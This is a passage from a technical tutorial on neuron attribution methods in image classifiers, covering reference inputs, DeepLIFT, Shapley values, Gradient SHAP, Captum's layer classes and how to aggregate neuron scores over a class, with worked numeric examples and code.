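q ranks first with the black image as the reference, but p ranks first by a wide margin with the grey image. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, and the choice of path doesn't affect them because the logit is linear in p and q. If p were 0.7 on the input image, its score with the black reference would be 3 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.6, even though increasing p always raises the logit.

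A black image represents the absence of an object well, but it can still contain something a neuron detects. A neuron that detects darkness, for example, is most active on a black image. Bias terms can have the same effect in neurons unrelated to darkness.

Averaging over more images doesn't remove this problem. The reference activation of p is 0.9 for every image, so p's score is always 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 lower than it would be with a reference input on which p is inactive. When researchers add up scores over a class, the total shift grows with the number of images.

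Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input whose output probability is close to zero, so that the scores account for nearly all of the output probability on the image. For a logit, zero has no special meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Even when the output is a probability, a reference input needs more than an output near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly and get a score of zero for "elephant". If this picture were the reference input, the hidden layer's reference activations would be responses to a microscope, so a neuron's score for "elephant" would depend on how it responded to the microscope. They therefore also want the reference input to carry no signal. An image of pure noise would qualify as well as a black one. They prefer black because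 it may produce cleaner pictures of edges, but that doesn't help in choosing a reference input for neurons.

Captum's default reference input of zeros often represents a grey image rather than a black one, so two researchers can get different rankings from the same class of images if one uses the default and the other passes a black image.

A researcher who works with activations directly has a wider choice of references. Schrouff and colleagues tried black and white images, and inputs for which the network's prediction is neutral. They also built reference activations by removing the part of the image's own activations that lies along a concept's direction. These reference activations need not match any real image. They expect the best choice to vary between applications. `LayerIntegratedGradients` doesn't accept reference activations, because it always computes them from a reference input.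 To supply them, the user has to split the network and apply `IntegratedGradients` to the upper part g, with the activations as its input.

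## DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP at a hidden layer

Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient dozens of times per image because it follows the whole path from a reference input to the image. DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP also measure change from a reference input, but they need far less computation. DeepLIFT uses only the two ends of the path, while Gradient SHAP takes gradients at a few random points along it.

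### DeepLIFT: multipliers in place of gradients

A gradient describes the response to a tiny change. DeepLIFT replaces it with the response to the actual change between the reference input and the image. Write Δh_j for the change in neuron j's activation, h_j(x) − h_j(x′), and C_j for the part of the change in the output that DeepLIFT assigns to that neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues define the neuron's multiplier as its contribution per unit of change:

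m_j = C_j / Δh_j.

They also require completeness, which they call "summation-to-delta".

Multipliers follow a chain rule of the same form as the one for gradients. If neuron j acts on the output f through neurons u_1, u_2 and so on in the next layer, then

m(h_j → f) = Σ_k m(h_j → u_k) · m(u_k → f).

A program can therefore compute multipliers by ordinary backpropagation, as long as it has a multiplier for each operation in the network. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinear function with one input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the ratio

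Δoutput / Δinput.

This ratio is the slope of the line between two points on the function's graph, one for the reference input and one for the image. If the input to a ReLU goes from −1 to 3, its output goes from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4, while the gradient at 3 is 1. When Δinput is almost zero, the ratio becomes numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead.

The table shows how the small network's values change from the reference input x′ = 0 to the input x = 1. The network's output, min(1, h1 + h2), equals 1 − ReLU(u), where u = 1 − h1 − h2.

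| Quantity | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u = 1 − h1 − h2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| ReLU(u) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output = 1 − ReLU(u) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier of the ReLU is −1 / −2 = 1/2. The steps before and after it each have a multiplier of −1, so the multiplier from either neuron to the output is (−1) · 1/2 · (−1) = 1/2. Both activations changed by 1, so each neuron's score is 1/2.

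Rescale also corrects the inflated score from the Saliency section, where gradient × activation gave a score of 1.01 to a unit with an activation of 1.01 that fed into ReLU(y − 1). With a reference activation of 0, the ReLU's input rises by 1.01 and its output by 0.01, so Rescale gives the unit a score of 0.01, which is the whole output. Constants such as the −1 get no score because they are the same for the actual and reference inputs.

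### How Rescale relates to Integrated Gradients

In the small network, Rescale gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients along the straight line between the activations. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale amounts to Integrated Gradients applied one layer at a time. This is because a one-input function's average gradient between two points equals Δoutput / Δinput. The two methods agree exactly if only one layer of such functions lies between the chosen neurons and the output, but they can differ if there are several nonlinear layers above the neurons.

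Like the straight-line method, Rescale uses only the upper network g and the activations at the two ends, so it gives the same result for h1 and h2. But it never runs g on intermediate activations, which might not arise from any image.

Unlike plain gradients, Rescale also gives the same score before and after a ReLU. If the ReLU's input changes by Δu and its output by Δh, the score before the ReLU is Δu · (Δh/Δu) · m = Δh · m, which is also the score after it. Here m is the multiplier from the ReLU's output onwards.

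### Equal networks with different scores

Integrated Gradients is implementation invariant, which means that its attributions depend only on the function a network computes. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule lacks this property, which Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists as one of the two cornerstones of Integrated Gradients.

Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, which are never negative, and the upper network computes min(1, a + b). A second network caps a at 1 before adding b, so it computes min(1, min(1, a) + b). The extra cap never affects the output, because the output is already 1 whenever a exceeds 1. Let both activations be 0 on the reference input, and let a = 3 and b = 2 on the image.

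| Upper network | Rescale score of a | Rescale score of b |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| min(1, min(1, a) + b) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Without the extra cap, the sum rises from 0 to 5 and the output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/5 and the scores of a and b are 3/5 and 2/5. With the extra cap, a has a multiplier of 1/3 at its own cap. The sum then rises only to 3, so the final cap also has a multiplier of 1/3. The score of a is 3 · 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/3, and the score of b is 2 · 1/3 = 2/3. The extra cap therefore reverses the ranking, although both sets of scores satisfy completeness. Straight-line Integrated Gradients gives 3/5 and 2/5 for both networks.

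The difference comes from the chain rule. Ordinary gradients are all evaluated at the same point, so their product doesn't depend on how we break the calculation into steps. Multipliers are ratios over large changes, and their product can depend on the steps. No experiment that changes a and b and records the output could distinguish these two networks, though one could argue that a neuron ranking should reflect how the upper layers are built, since it is about the network's internals.

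### RevealCancel: when neurons cancel each other

Rescale can also mislead when two neurons push the same nonlinear function in opposite directions. Shrikumar and colleagues use the minimum of two values as an example, which a network can compute as

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Suppose a and b are both 0 on the reference input, and a = 5 and b = 3 on the image. The output then rises from 0 to 3. The ReLU's input and output both rise by 2, so its multiplier is 1. Neuron a gets 5 through the direct route and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, while b gets all 3, even though setting a to 0 would lower the output to 0. Gradient × activation and Integrated Gradients also give b the entire score.

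The RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative contributions to the ReLU's input separately. Let f be the nonlinear function, u⁰ its input on the reference, and Δu⁺ and Δu⁻ the positive and negative parts of the change in its input. The effect of the positive part is

Δy⁺ = ½[f(u⁰ + Δu⁺) − f(u⁰)] + ½[f(u⁰ + Δu⁻ + Δu⁺) − f(u⁰ + Δu⁻)].

This is the average of adding the positive part first and adding it second. The formula for the negative part swaps the two signs.

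In the example, the positive part is 5 and the negative part is −3. Adding 5 first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 2, for an average of 3.5. Adding −3 first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output from 5 to 2, for an average of −1.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so neuron a gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and b gets −(−1.5) = 1.5.

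RevealCancel only separates positive contributions from negative ones. Within each sign, it still divides the credit among neurons in proportion to their contributions. In the small network, both neurons lower u, so RevealCancel gives each 1/2, as Rescale does.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on images of handwritten digits. They used the scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase so that the network would classify one digit as another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel shifted the network's output toward the other digit the most, and using Rescale in some layers instead made the results worse. In a second test, one task was to detect whether simulated DNA contained both of two short patterns. Rescale and Integrated Gradients sometimes missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

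But using RevealCancel in every layer made the DNA scores noisier than using it only in the fully connected layer, with Rescale in the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this is because the inputs to a convolutional neuron that stays inactive may be only noise, and Rescale gives those inputs a score of zero, while RevealCancel may not. The tests concerned pixels and DNA letters, so they are only indirect evidence about rankings of hidden neurons.

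### Which output to explain

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences", the DeepLIFT paper, recommends explaining the logit instead of the probability. Completeness requires the scores for a probability to add up to the change in that probability, so a neuron can contribute more to the logit and still get a lower score. In the paper's example, the logit is x₁ + x₂, a sigmoid turns it into a probability, and the reference value of both x₁ and x₂ is 0. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ are both 100, the probability is still almost 1, but x₁ gets only 0.25, although its contribution to the logit has doubled. This matters when a researcher adds up scores over many images.

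When the target is a logit, a neuron that raises every class's logit equally gets a high score even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues propose subtracting a neuron's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to the class of interest. Suppose one neuron in a ten-class network contributes 4 to every logit, and another contributes 1 to "cat" and 0 to the other classes. For "cat", their raw scores are 4 and 1, but their adjusted scores are 0 and 0.9. Captum's `LayerDeepLift` doesn't make this adjustment, so the user has to compute the scores for every class and subtract the average.

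### DeepLIFT in Captum

According to Captum's documentation, its DeepLIFT classes support only the Rescale rule and a limited number of nonlinear functions. The favourable results for RevealCancel, and neuron rankings computed with that rule in the original DeepLIFT software, therefore may not carry over to `LayerDeepLift`.

`LayerDeepLift` runs the image and the reference input through the network together, so each nonlinear function's values for both inputs are available. During the backward pass, it replaces the gradients of supported functions with Δoutput / Δinput. At the chosen layer, it multiplies the result by h(x) − h(x′), as Captum's source code shows. This takes one forward and one backward pass on the pair. The documentation describes the quality as comparable to that of Integrated Gradients and recommends DeepLIFT for large datasets because it is faster. A later section gives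 measured errors and running times.

Captum's source code lists ReLU and several of its variants, GELU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus, softmax and max-pooling as supported modules. Other activation modules, such as SiLU, keep their ordinary gradients without raising an error, so the scores may fail completeness. Setting `return_convergence_delta=True` helps detect this. Rescale involves no numerical integration, so a delta much larger than rounding error suggests an unsupported operation or a skip connection around the layer.

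DeepLIFT scores for the same network can also differ between versions of Captum. Captum originally applied Rescale only to modules, such as an `nn.ReLU` object, and missed functions that the network calls directly, such as `torch.exp`. The current code also handles many direct calls, including ReLU, GELU, softmax and matrix multiplication.

Captum's current code also has a rule for multiplying two activations, which Rescale doesn't cover because Rescale applies to functions with one input. Suppose one activation rises from 0 to 2 and the other from 0 to 3, so their product rises from 0 to 6. Multiplying each activation's ordinary gradient by its change gives 6 for each, a total of 12, which is twice the change in the product. Captum's rule gives each activation 3, for the correct total of 6.

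Captum can raise an error when a network uses the same `nn.ReLU` object in several places, because it stores only one set of values for each module. The error message contains an instruction to use each module only once. Creating a separate ReLU for each place fixes the problem without changing what the network computes.

### Shapley values

RevealCancel averages over two orders of adding contributions. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, extend this idea to all the neurons in a layer. We switch the neurons one at a time from their reference activations to their activations on the image. A neuron's Shapley value is the resulting change in the output when that neuron is switched, averaged over every possible order.

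In the small network, whichever neuron switches first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each neuron goes first in one of the two orders, so both Shapley values are 1/2. Three neurons have 6 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so an exact calculation is infeasible for a layer of 12,288 neurons.

Attribution scores based on Shapley values are called SHAP values, following Lundberg and Lee (2017). Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values, as does *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021). Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values with random sampling.

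### Gradient SHAP and its assumptions

For pixels, Gradient SHAP repeats four steps and averages the results:

1. Draw a reference input x′ at random from a set that the user supplies.
2. Add random noise to the image x, if the user has asked for it.
3. Pick a random number α between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply it by x − x′.

With a single reference input and no noise, the average over α equals the Integrated Gradients score. With several reference inputs, Gradient SHAP estimates the average of their Integrated Gradients scores, called expected gradients. On average, the pixel scores add up to the output on the image minus the mean output on the reference inputs.

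According to Captum's documentation, these scores approximate SHAP values only if the features are independent and the explanation is linear between the reference input and the image. Linearity makes the gradient the same all along the path. Changing a feature from its reference value to its image value then has the same effect regardless of which other features have already changed, so multiplying the gradient by the feature's change gives its Shapley value. Independence justifies mixing features from the image with features from the reference input, as the Shapley calculation does.

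Neurons in one layer break the independence assumption because they all respond to the same image. In the small network, h2 = ReLU(2h1 − 1), so h1 determines h2. The Shapley calculation uses the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which no input between 0 and 1 can produce. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring neurons in a channel respond to overlapping patches of the image, and neurons at the same position in different channels respond to the same patch.

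Linearity fails as well whenever the output saturates. It does hold at the last hidden layer if the output is a logit.

### What Captum computes at a hidden layer

A natural layer version of Gradient SHAP would pick random points on the straight line between the reference activations and the image's activations. `LayerGradientShap` instead picks them on the line between the reference input and the image. The calculation in Captum's source code has three parts:

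- It mixes the image and the reference input in a random proportion, runs the mixture through the network, and takes the gradient of the output with respect to the chosen layer.
- It runs the unmixed image and the unmixed reference input through the network and subtracts their activations in that layer.
- It multiplies the gradient by this full difference in activation.

For one reference input and no noise, the expected score is

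score_j = (h_j(x) − h_j(x′)) · influence_j(x),

where influence_j(x) is the internal influence from the previous section, the neuron's average gradient as the input moves from the reference to the image. With `multiply_by_inputs=False`, `LayerGradientShap` leaves out the difference in activation and estimates internal influence directly.

In the small network, both gradients are 1 until α reaches 2/3 and 0 afterwards. Both activations change by 1 in total, so each has an expected score of 2/3. The scores add up to 4/3, but the output changed by only 1, so completeness fails. Averaging over more samples doesn't help, because their total converges to 4/3.

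The extra 1/3 arises because `LayerGradientShap` averages the gradient before multiplying it by the activation's total change, while conductance multiplies the gradient at each point by the activation's rate of change there and then averages. h1 rises steadily, so both methods give it 2/3. But h2 makes two-thirds of its rise after the output has stopped responding. Conductance counts only the earlier third, while `LayerGradientShap` applies the average gradient of 2/3 to the whole rise. More generally, `LayerGradientShap` gives a higher score than conductance to a neuron whose activation rises mostly where its gradient is low.

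| Method | Score of h1 | Score of h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Straight-line Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| `LayerGradientShap`, expected scores | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

According to Captum's documentation for `LayerGradientShap`, the scores must add up to very nearly the change in the output. This holds on average in the two cases where the straight and curved paths give the same scores. One is a convolution directly on the image, with values read before the ReLU, and the other is the last hidden layer, with a logit as the output. In the layers between, a large convergence delta can come from the formula itself as well as from too few samples.

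To get a layer version that satisfies completeness on average, a user can split the network and apply Captum's ordinary `GradientShap` to g, with the activations as g's input. This gives expected scores of 1/2 and 1/2 in the small network.

### Sampling error with five samples

By default, `LayerGradientShap` uses five samples per image and adds no noise. The user has to supply the reference inputs, and the documentation recommends more than one.

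Five samples give a rough estimate for a single image. In the small network, each sample gives both neurons a score of 1 with probability 2/3 and a score of 0 with probability 1/3. The average of five samples has an expected value of 0.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.21. In about one in 240 runs, all five samples fall where the output is saturated, and both neurons score zero, as they do with Saliency.

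Summing scores over a class reduces the relative error because the errors on different images partly cancel. For 1,000 images that behave like this example, a neuron's expected total is about 667, with a standard deviation of about 7. The relative error falls from about 32% for one image to 1% for the class. This takes 5,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 50,000 for Integrated Gradients at its default setting.

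The completeness error doesn't shrink in the same way. The two expected totals add up to about 1,333, while the change in the output adds up to 1,000.

Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same images can rank neurons with similar scores differently. Reproducing a ranking requires setting NumPy's random seed as well as PyTorch's, because Captum draws the mixing proportions with NumPy.

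### DeepLiftShap

DeepLiftShap takes a set of reference inputs, as Gradient SHAP does, and averages the DeepLIFT scores computed against each one. Captum's layer version, `LayerDeepLiftShap`, uses the Rescale rule and requires at least two reference inputs. If Captum supports all the operations above the layer, the scores for each pair of image and reference input satisfy completeness, so the averaged scores sum to the output on the image minus the mean output on the reference inputs.

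In the previous section's example, the logit was 3p + 2q. The scores of p and q were 0.3 and 1.0 with a black reference input, and 2.7 and 0.2 with a grey one. `LayerDeepLiftShap` averages these to 1.5 and 0.6, so p ranks first. `LayerGradientShap` has the same expected scores here because the logit is linear, but it estimates them from five random draws of the two reference inputs. If it draws the grey image at most once, q ranks first. This happens in about 19% of runs on a single image.

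`LayerDeepLiftShap` avoids this randomness by pairing every image with every reference input, which takes more compute. For 1,000 images and 20 reference inputs, it processes 20,000 pairs. The choice of reference inputs still affects the ranking. If the user supplied nine black images and one grey one, the average scores would be 0.54 for p and 0.92 for q, and q would rank first.

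## Adding up scores over all examples of a class

The four methods score neurons on one image at a time. To rank neurons for a whole class, researchers usually add up each neuron's scores over many images of that class. If s_j(x) is the score of neuron j on image x, its class total is

T_j = Σ_x s_j(x), summed over the chosen images x.

Vu and colleagues ranked neurons by their class totals and compared these rankings with NeuCEPT's. Several choices in computing the totals can change which neurons rank highest.

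### The procedure

1. Choose a hidden layer, a class c and a set of images of that class.
2. For each image, compute every neuron's score for the output of class c.
3. To rank channels instead of neurons, combine the scores at all positions of each channel.
4. Add up the scores over the images.
5. Sort the totals from highest to lowest and keep the top k.

For the example layer with 12 channels of 32 by 32 positions, the code looks like this:

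```python
from captum.attr import LayerConductance

model.eval()
method = LayerConductance(model, model.conv1)
totals = 0

for images in loader:                       # images of class c only
    scores = method.attribute(images, baselines=reference, target=c)
    # scores = scores.sum(dim=(2, 3))       # to rank channels
    # scores = scores.abs()                 # for absolute totals
    totals = totals + scores.detach().sum(dim=0)

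ranking = totals.flatten().argsort(descending=True)
top_k = ranking[:k]
```

`model.eval()` turns off dropout, which would otherwise switch neurons off at random during scoring. As written, the code ranks all 12,288 neurons. `flatten` numbers them channel by channel, so dividing an index by 1,024 and dropping the remainder gives the neuron's channel. Using another attribution method means replacing `LayerConductance` with a different class, and Saliency needs no `baselines`.

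Dividing every total by the number of images gives the class mean, which ranks the neurons in the same order. The mean is easier to compare between classes with different numbers of images.

Captum's tutorial on a recommender model uses a model that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. It computes the conductance of 367 neurons on 497 ads with a predicted click probability above 0.999, then adds up each neuron's scores over these ads with `sum(axis=0)`. The tutorial warns that positive and negative scores can cancel, and recommends also looking at each neuron's scores on individual examples.

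### Three neurons and four images

Suppose a class has four images, and three neurons have these scores:

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Signed total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 16 |

Signed totals rank the neurons P, Q, R. Absolute totals rank them R, P, Q.

Suppose the network recognises images 1 and 2 by one internal process and images 3 and 4 by another. Only Q's scores separate the two pairs. P has the same score on every image, and R has one positive and one negative score in each pair. Yet Q ranks second by signed total and last by absolute total. A total measures how much a neuron contributes over the class but doesn't show which images the contribution came from. Ranking the neurons by how much their scores vary wouldn't put Q first either, because R's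 scores vary more.

The totals also depend on the mix of images. If the class had three images like the first, where Q scores 3, and one like the last, where Q scores 0, Q's total would be 9. P scores 2 on every image, so its total would be 8. Adding up scores puts neurons that serve an uncommon process at a disadvantage. In a class of 100 images, a neuron that scores 3 on ten unusual images and 0 on the rest has a total of 30, while a neuron that scores 0.5 on every image has a total of 50.

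Another option is to add up ranks instead of scores. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) considers the same problem when measuring how much each training example influences a language model. It explains that an average can mislead because opposing scores can cancel or a few large scores can outweigh the rest. One of its alternatives ranks the training examples separately for each test example and then adds up the ranks. For neurons, this means giving each neuron one point for every neuron it outscores on an image. P, Q and R then all finish with 4 points. Ranks stop R's large scores from dominating, but they don't single out Q.

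### Signed or absolute scores

A signed total estimates a neuron's net contribution to the class. If the method satisfies completeness, the signed totals of all neurons in the layer add up to the total change in the output over the images. An absolute total measures how strongly a neuron affects the output in either direction, but absolute totals need not add up to that change.

The two totals differ in size only for neurons whose scores change sign between images, and the number of such neurons depends on the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues plotted the signs of the conductances of 256 filters in their sentiment network on about 4,000 sentences. Very few filters had both positive and negative conductances, so the two totals would have the same size for most filters. In Captum's tutorial, the last layer has 256 neurons. On 82 ads with a predicted click probability above 0.6, 24 of them always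 scored zero, another 45 never scored above zero, and the other 187 had positive or mixed scores.

A researcher can check for cancellation by dividing a neuron's absolute total by the size of its signed total. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses this ratio to measure cancellation among the connections and paths leading out of a neuron. For totals over images, the ratio is 1 for P and Q, whose scores never change sign, and infinite for R, whose signed total is zero.

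The choice also matters for neurons whose scores are always negative. They rank at the bottom by signed total but can rank near the top by absolute total, even though the two totals have the same size. A researcher using signed totals can sort by their absolute values to keep these neurons. This isn't the same as taking absolute values before adding, since R would still get 0 rather than its absolute total of 16.

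*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that plain-gradient methods for pixels consistently depended on taking absolute values, while methods that integrate gradients depended on it less. The benchmark therefore uses absolute scores for the gradient methods and signed scores for the integrated ones. *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) instead averaged absolute values for every method, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. If Saliency is compared using absolute scores and Integrated Gradients using signed scores, a difference between them could come from the method, the treatment of sign, or both.

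Keeping or dropping the sign also affects how many neurons seem to matter. One way to choose k is to keep adding neurons until they account for 90% of the total. With signed scores, P and Q are enough, because their totals of 8 and 6 make up the whole net total of 14. The absolute totals add up to 30, and R and P reach only 24, so we need all three neurons to pass 27. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applied the 90% rule to the components of a language model on 115 individual predictions. The rule kept tens of components when measured against the net total and tens of thousands when using absolute values.

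### Positions or channels

An object can appear anywhere in an image, so a convolutional neuron that detects part of it may respond on only a few images. Suppose one channel detects whiskers and contributes 1 to the "cat" logit on each of 100 images, at a different position each time. The channel's total is 100, but each of the 100 neurons involved has a total of 1. A neuron that responds to the image border and scores 0.1 on every image has a total of 10, so it ranks above all of them. Ranking individual neurons by their totals therefore favours those that respond to things that stay in place, such as borders, backgrounds and centred objects.

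Dhamdhere and colleagues rank channels by adding up the conductances of all neurons that share a filter. *Choose Your Neuron* (Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) averages the gradient over a channel's positions. Summing or averaging a score over positions ranks the channels in a layer the same way, because they all have the same number of positions.

Taking the maximum score instead of the sum can rank neurons differently. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) computes gradient × activation at every token (a word or piece of a word) and keeps each neuron's highest score. In the example layer, a channel that scores 9 at one position and 0 elsewhere ranks above a channel that scores 1 everywhere if we take the maximum, but below it if we add up the scores, because the totals are 9 and 1,024.

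When a researcher ranks channels by absolute scores, the ranking also depends on whether they take absolute values before or after adding over positions. If a channel scores 5 at one position and −5 at another, adding first gives 0 and taking absolute values first gives 10. The code above adds over positions first, so it measures the size of the channel's net contribution for each image.

### Logits or probabilities

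Scores for the logit and the probability differ partly in scale, which doesn't affect how neurons rank on a single image. But when scores are added up over a class, the scale of each image's scores determines how much that image contributes to the total.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a softmax probability with respect to a hidden unit. Write z_k for the logit of class k and p_k for its probability. Their formula rearranges to

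∂p_c/∂h_j = p_c(1 − p_c) · [∂z_c/∂h_j − Σ_{k≠c} w_k · ∂z_k/∂h_j], with w_k = p_k/(1 − p_c).

The weights w_k add up to 1, so the bracket compares the neuron's effect on the logit of class c with its weighted average effect on the other logits, where likelier classes get more weight. The factor in front, p_c(1 − p_c), is the slope of the softmax, and it gives more weight to uncertain images, as it does with two classes. The slope is 0.24 at p_c = 0.6 and 0.0099 at p_c = 0.99. If the brackets are equal, an image with p_c = 0.6 counts about 24 times as much in the class total as one with p_c = 0.99.

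*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the image classifier ResNet-18 identifies a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The gradients of the probability are almost zero, and the resulting map of important regions misses the animal, while a map based on the logit highlights it. Such an image would add almost nothing to a class total of scores based on the probability.

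The bracket is still useful because it removes any effect that a neuron has equally on all logits, which a logit score keeps. Training doesn't prevent such effects, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the same term to every logit of a classifier, and this term depends on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities don't change, but maps based on logits become badly distorted. If logit scores are added up over a class, these corner units could rank near the top for every class.

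Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. They saw little difference from the probability in their pictures, with a few exceptions. For a plain gradient on one image, the relative scores must be the same, because taking the logarithm only divides all the scores by p. Over a class, the logarithm makes the imbalance worse, because the factor in front of the bracket becomes 1 − p. This is 0.4 for the uncertain image and 0.01 for the confident one, a ratio of 40.

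Cai proposes adding the logit to the log-probability. The scores then don't vanish on confident images, but they also keep any effect that the neuron has on every logit. A researcher who wants only the bracket can use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the output. The gradient of the log-odds is exactly the bracket, so every image gets a factor of 1. In Captum, this requires a forward function that returns the logit of class c minus the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials.

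The 24-fold weighting applies to Saliency and gradient × activation. Under Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, an image's scores add up to its change in probability. With a reference probability near zero, that is about 0.99 for the confident image and 0.6 for the uncertain one, so the confident image counts somewhat more. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients and think probabilities may give more robust results for methods that integrate along a path. But in the backdoor benchmark, integrated methods did better with logits. The benchmark's results concern pixels, and Lerma and Lucas rely mainly on theory, so neither source is enough to decide between logits and probabilities for neurons.

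*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that a test that measures changes in the class probability gives methods that start from the probability an obvious advantage over methods that start from the logit.

### Which images to include

"All examples of a class" can mean every image with the label, every image that the network assigns to the class, or only the images that meet both conditions. Cai notes that earlier studies usually explained the true label or used only correctly classified images. Cai instead explains the predicted label, because errors are informative too. In one example, ResNet-18 mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the explanation highlights the tail instead of the whole body.

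Which images to include when ranking neurons depends on the purpose. Using only correctly classified images shows how the network arrives at the right class. Including misclassified images from the class adds scores for an output that was not the network's highest.

A few misclassified images can outweigh many correctly classified ones in a total based on probability gradients. Suppose a class has 95 correctly classified images with p = 0.99 and five misclassified images with p = 0.3. The five misclassified images have a combined weight of 5 × 0.21 = 1.05, which is more than the 95 × 0.0099 = 0.94 for the correct ones.

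Selecting examples by confidence can also change the result. Captum's tutorial adds up Integrated Gradients scores for a recommender's input features. On the 497 ads with predictions above 0.999, the categorical features dominate. On a broader set of 1,100 ads, the numerical features are much more prominent. The broader set includes many ads that the model predicts users will ignore, so its scores partly explain a different prediction.

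### Evidence that class averages carry information

Leino and colleagues build averaging into their definition of influence. For a network split into h and g, the influence of neuron j over a distribution P of images is

χ_j = ∫ (∂g/∂h_j) · P(x) dx, with the gradient taken at h(x).

It is the neuron's average gradient over the images in P. If P contains a single image, the average is the signed gradient from the Saliency section. If P gives equal weight to every image of a class, it is the signed class total divided by the number of images. If P covers the line from a reference input to an image, it is internal influence.

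They tested the class version by building what they call class experts from the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 neurons. For each class, they kept some neurons with the most positive average influence and some with the most negative, and set the rest to zero. They tried different numbers of each and chose the combination with the best recall, the share of the class's images that the network recognises. They also built experts from the neurons with the highest average activation.

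| Class | Original network | Expert by influence | Expert by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

The best influence experts used less than a quarter of the neurons, and as few as 1% were enough to match the original network. Experts based on activation needed at least half the neurons to match it. Average gradients therefore found useful neurons that average activations missed.

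The improvement over the original network is harder to interpret. Removing neurons that support other classes makes the network predict the target class more often, which raises recall but should also cause false alarms. Yet Leino and colleagues report a precision of 1.0 in every case, which means no false alarms. This is surprising even for the original network, since Cai reports that PyTorch's version of VGG16 classifies only 71.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The comparison between influence and activation is less affected, because both experts went through the same kind of selection.

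To test class rankings, Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five dog breeds or five kinds of boat, with about 30 training and 20 test images per class. They combined each filter's scores over the training images of each class, kept the k filters with the highest combined score for any class, and trained a new linear classifier on those filters alone. The table gives its accuracy over all four sets, where guessing would give 20%.

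| Ranking method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52% | 48.51% | 60.45% |
| Internal influence | 48.50% | 62.23% | 72.50% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94% | 76.01% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 68.85% | 81.58% | 87.79% |

Conductance does clearly better with five filters, but gradient × activation does nearly as well with 20. The test shows that high-ranking filters carry information about the class, but not how much the original network relies on them, because the new classifier learns its own weights.

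Gradients also appear to be consistent within a class. Selvaraju and colleagues computed average gradients for the channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained on 50 animal species. Over 10,000 images, the rankings of channels had an average correlation of 0.817 between images of the same class and 0.076 between images of different classes.

Similar gradients don't imply that the network processes the images in the same way, so a class average may be a worse summary than it seems. Each gradient is of the output for the image's own class, so images of different classes also have different outputs to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues found that a neuron's importance for a class depended only weakly on the image, and that they could compute it from unrelated photographs. In the extreme case, the last hidden layer, the gradient of a logit is the same for every image, even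 if the class contains several distinct kinds of image.

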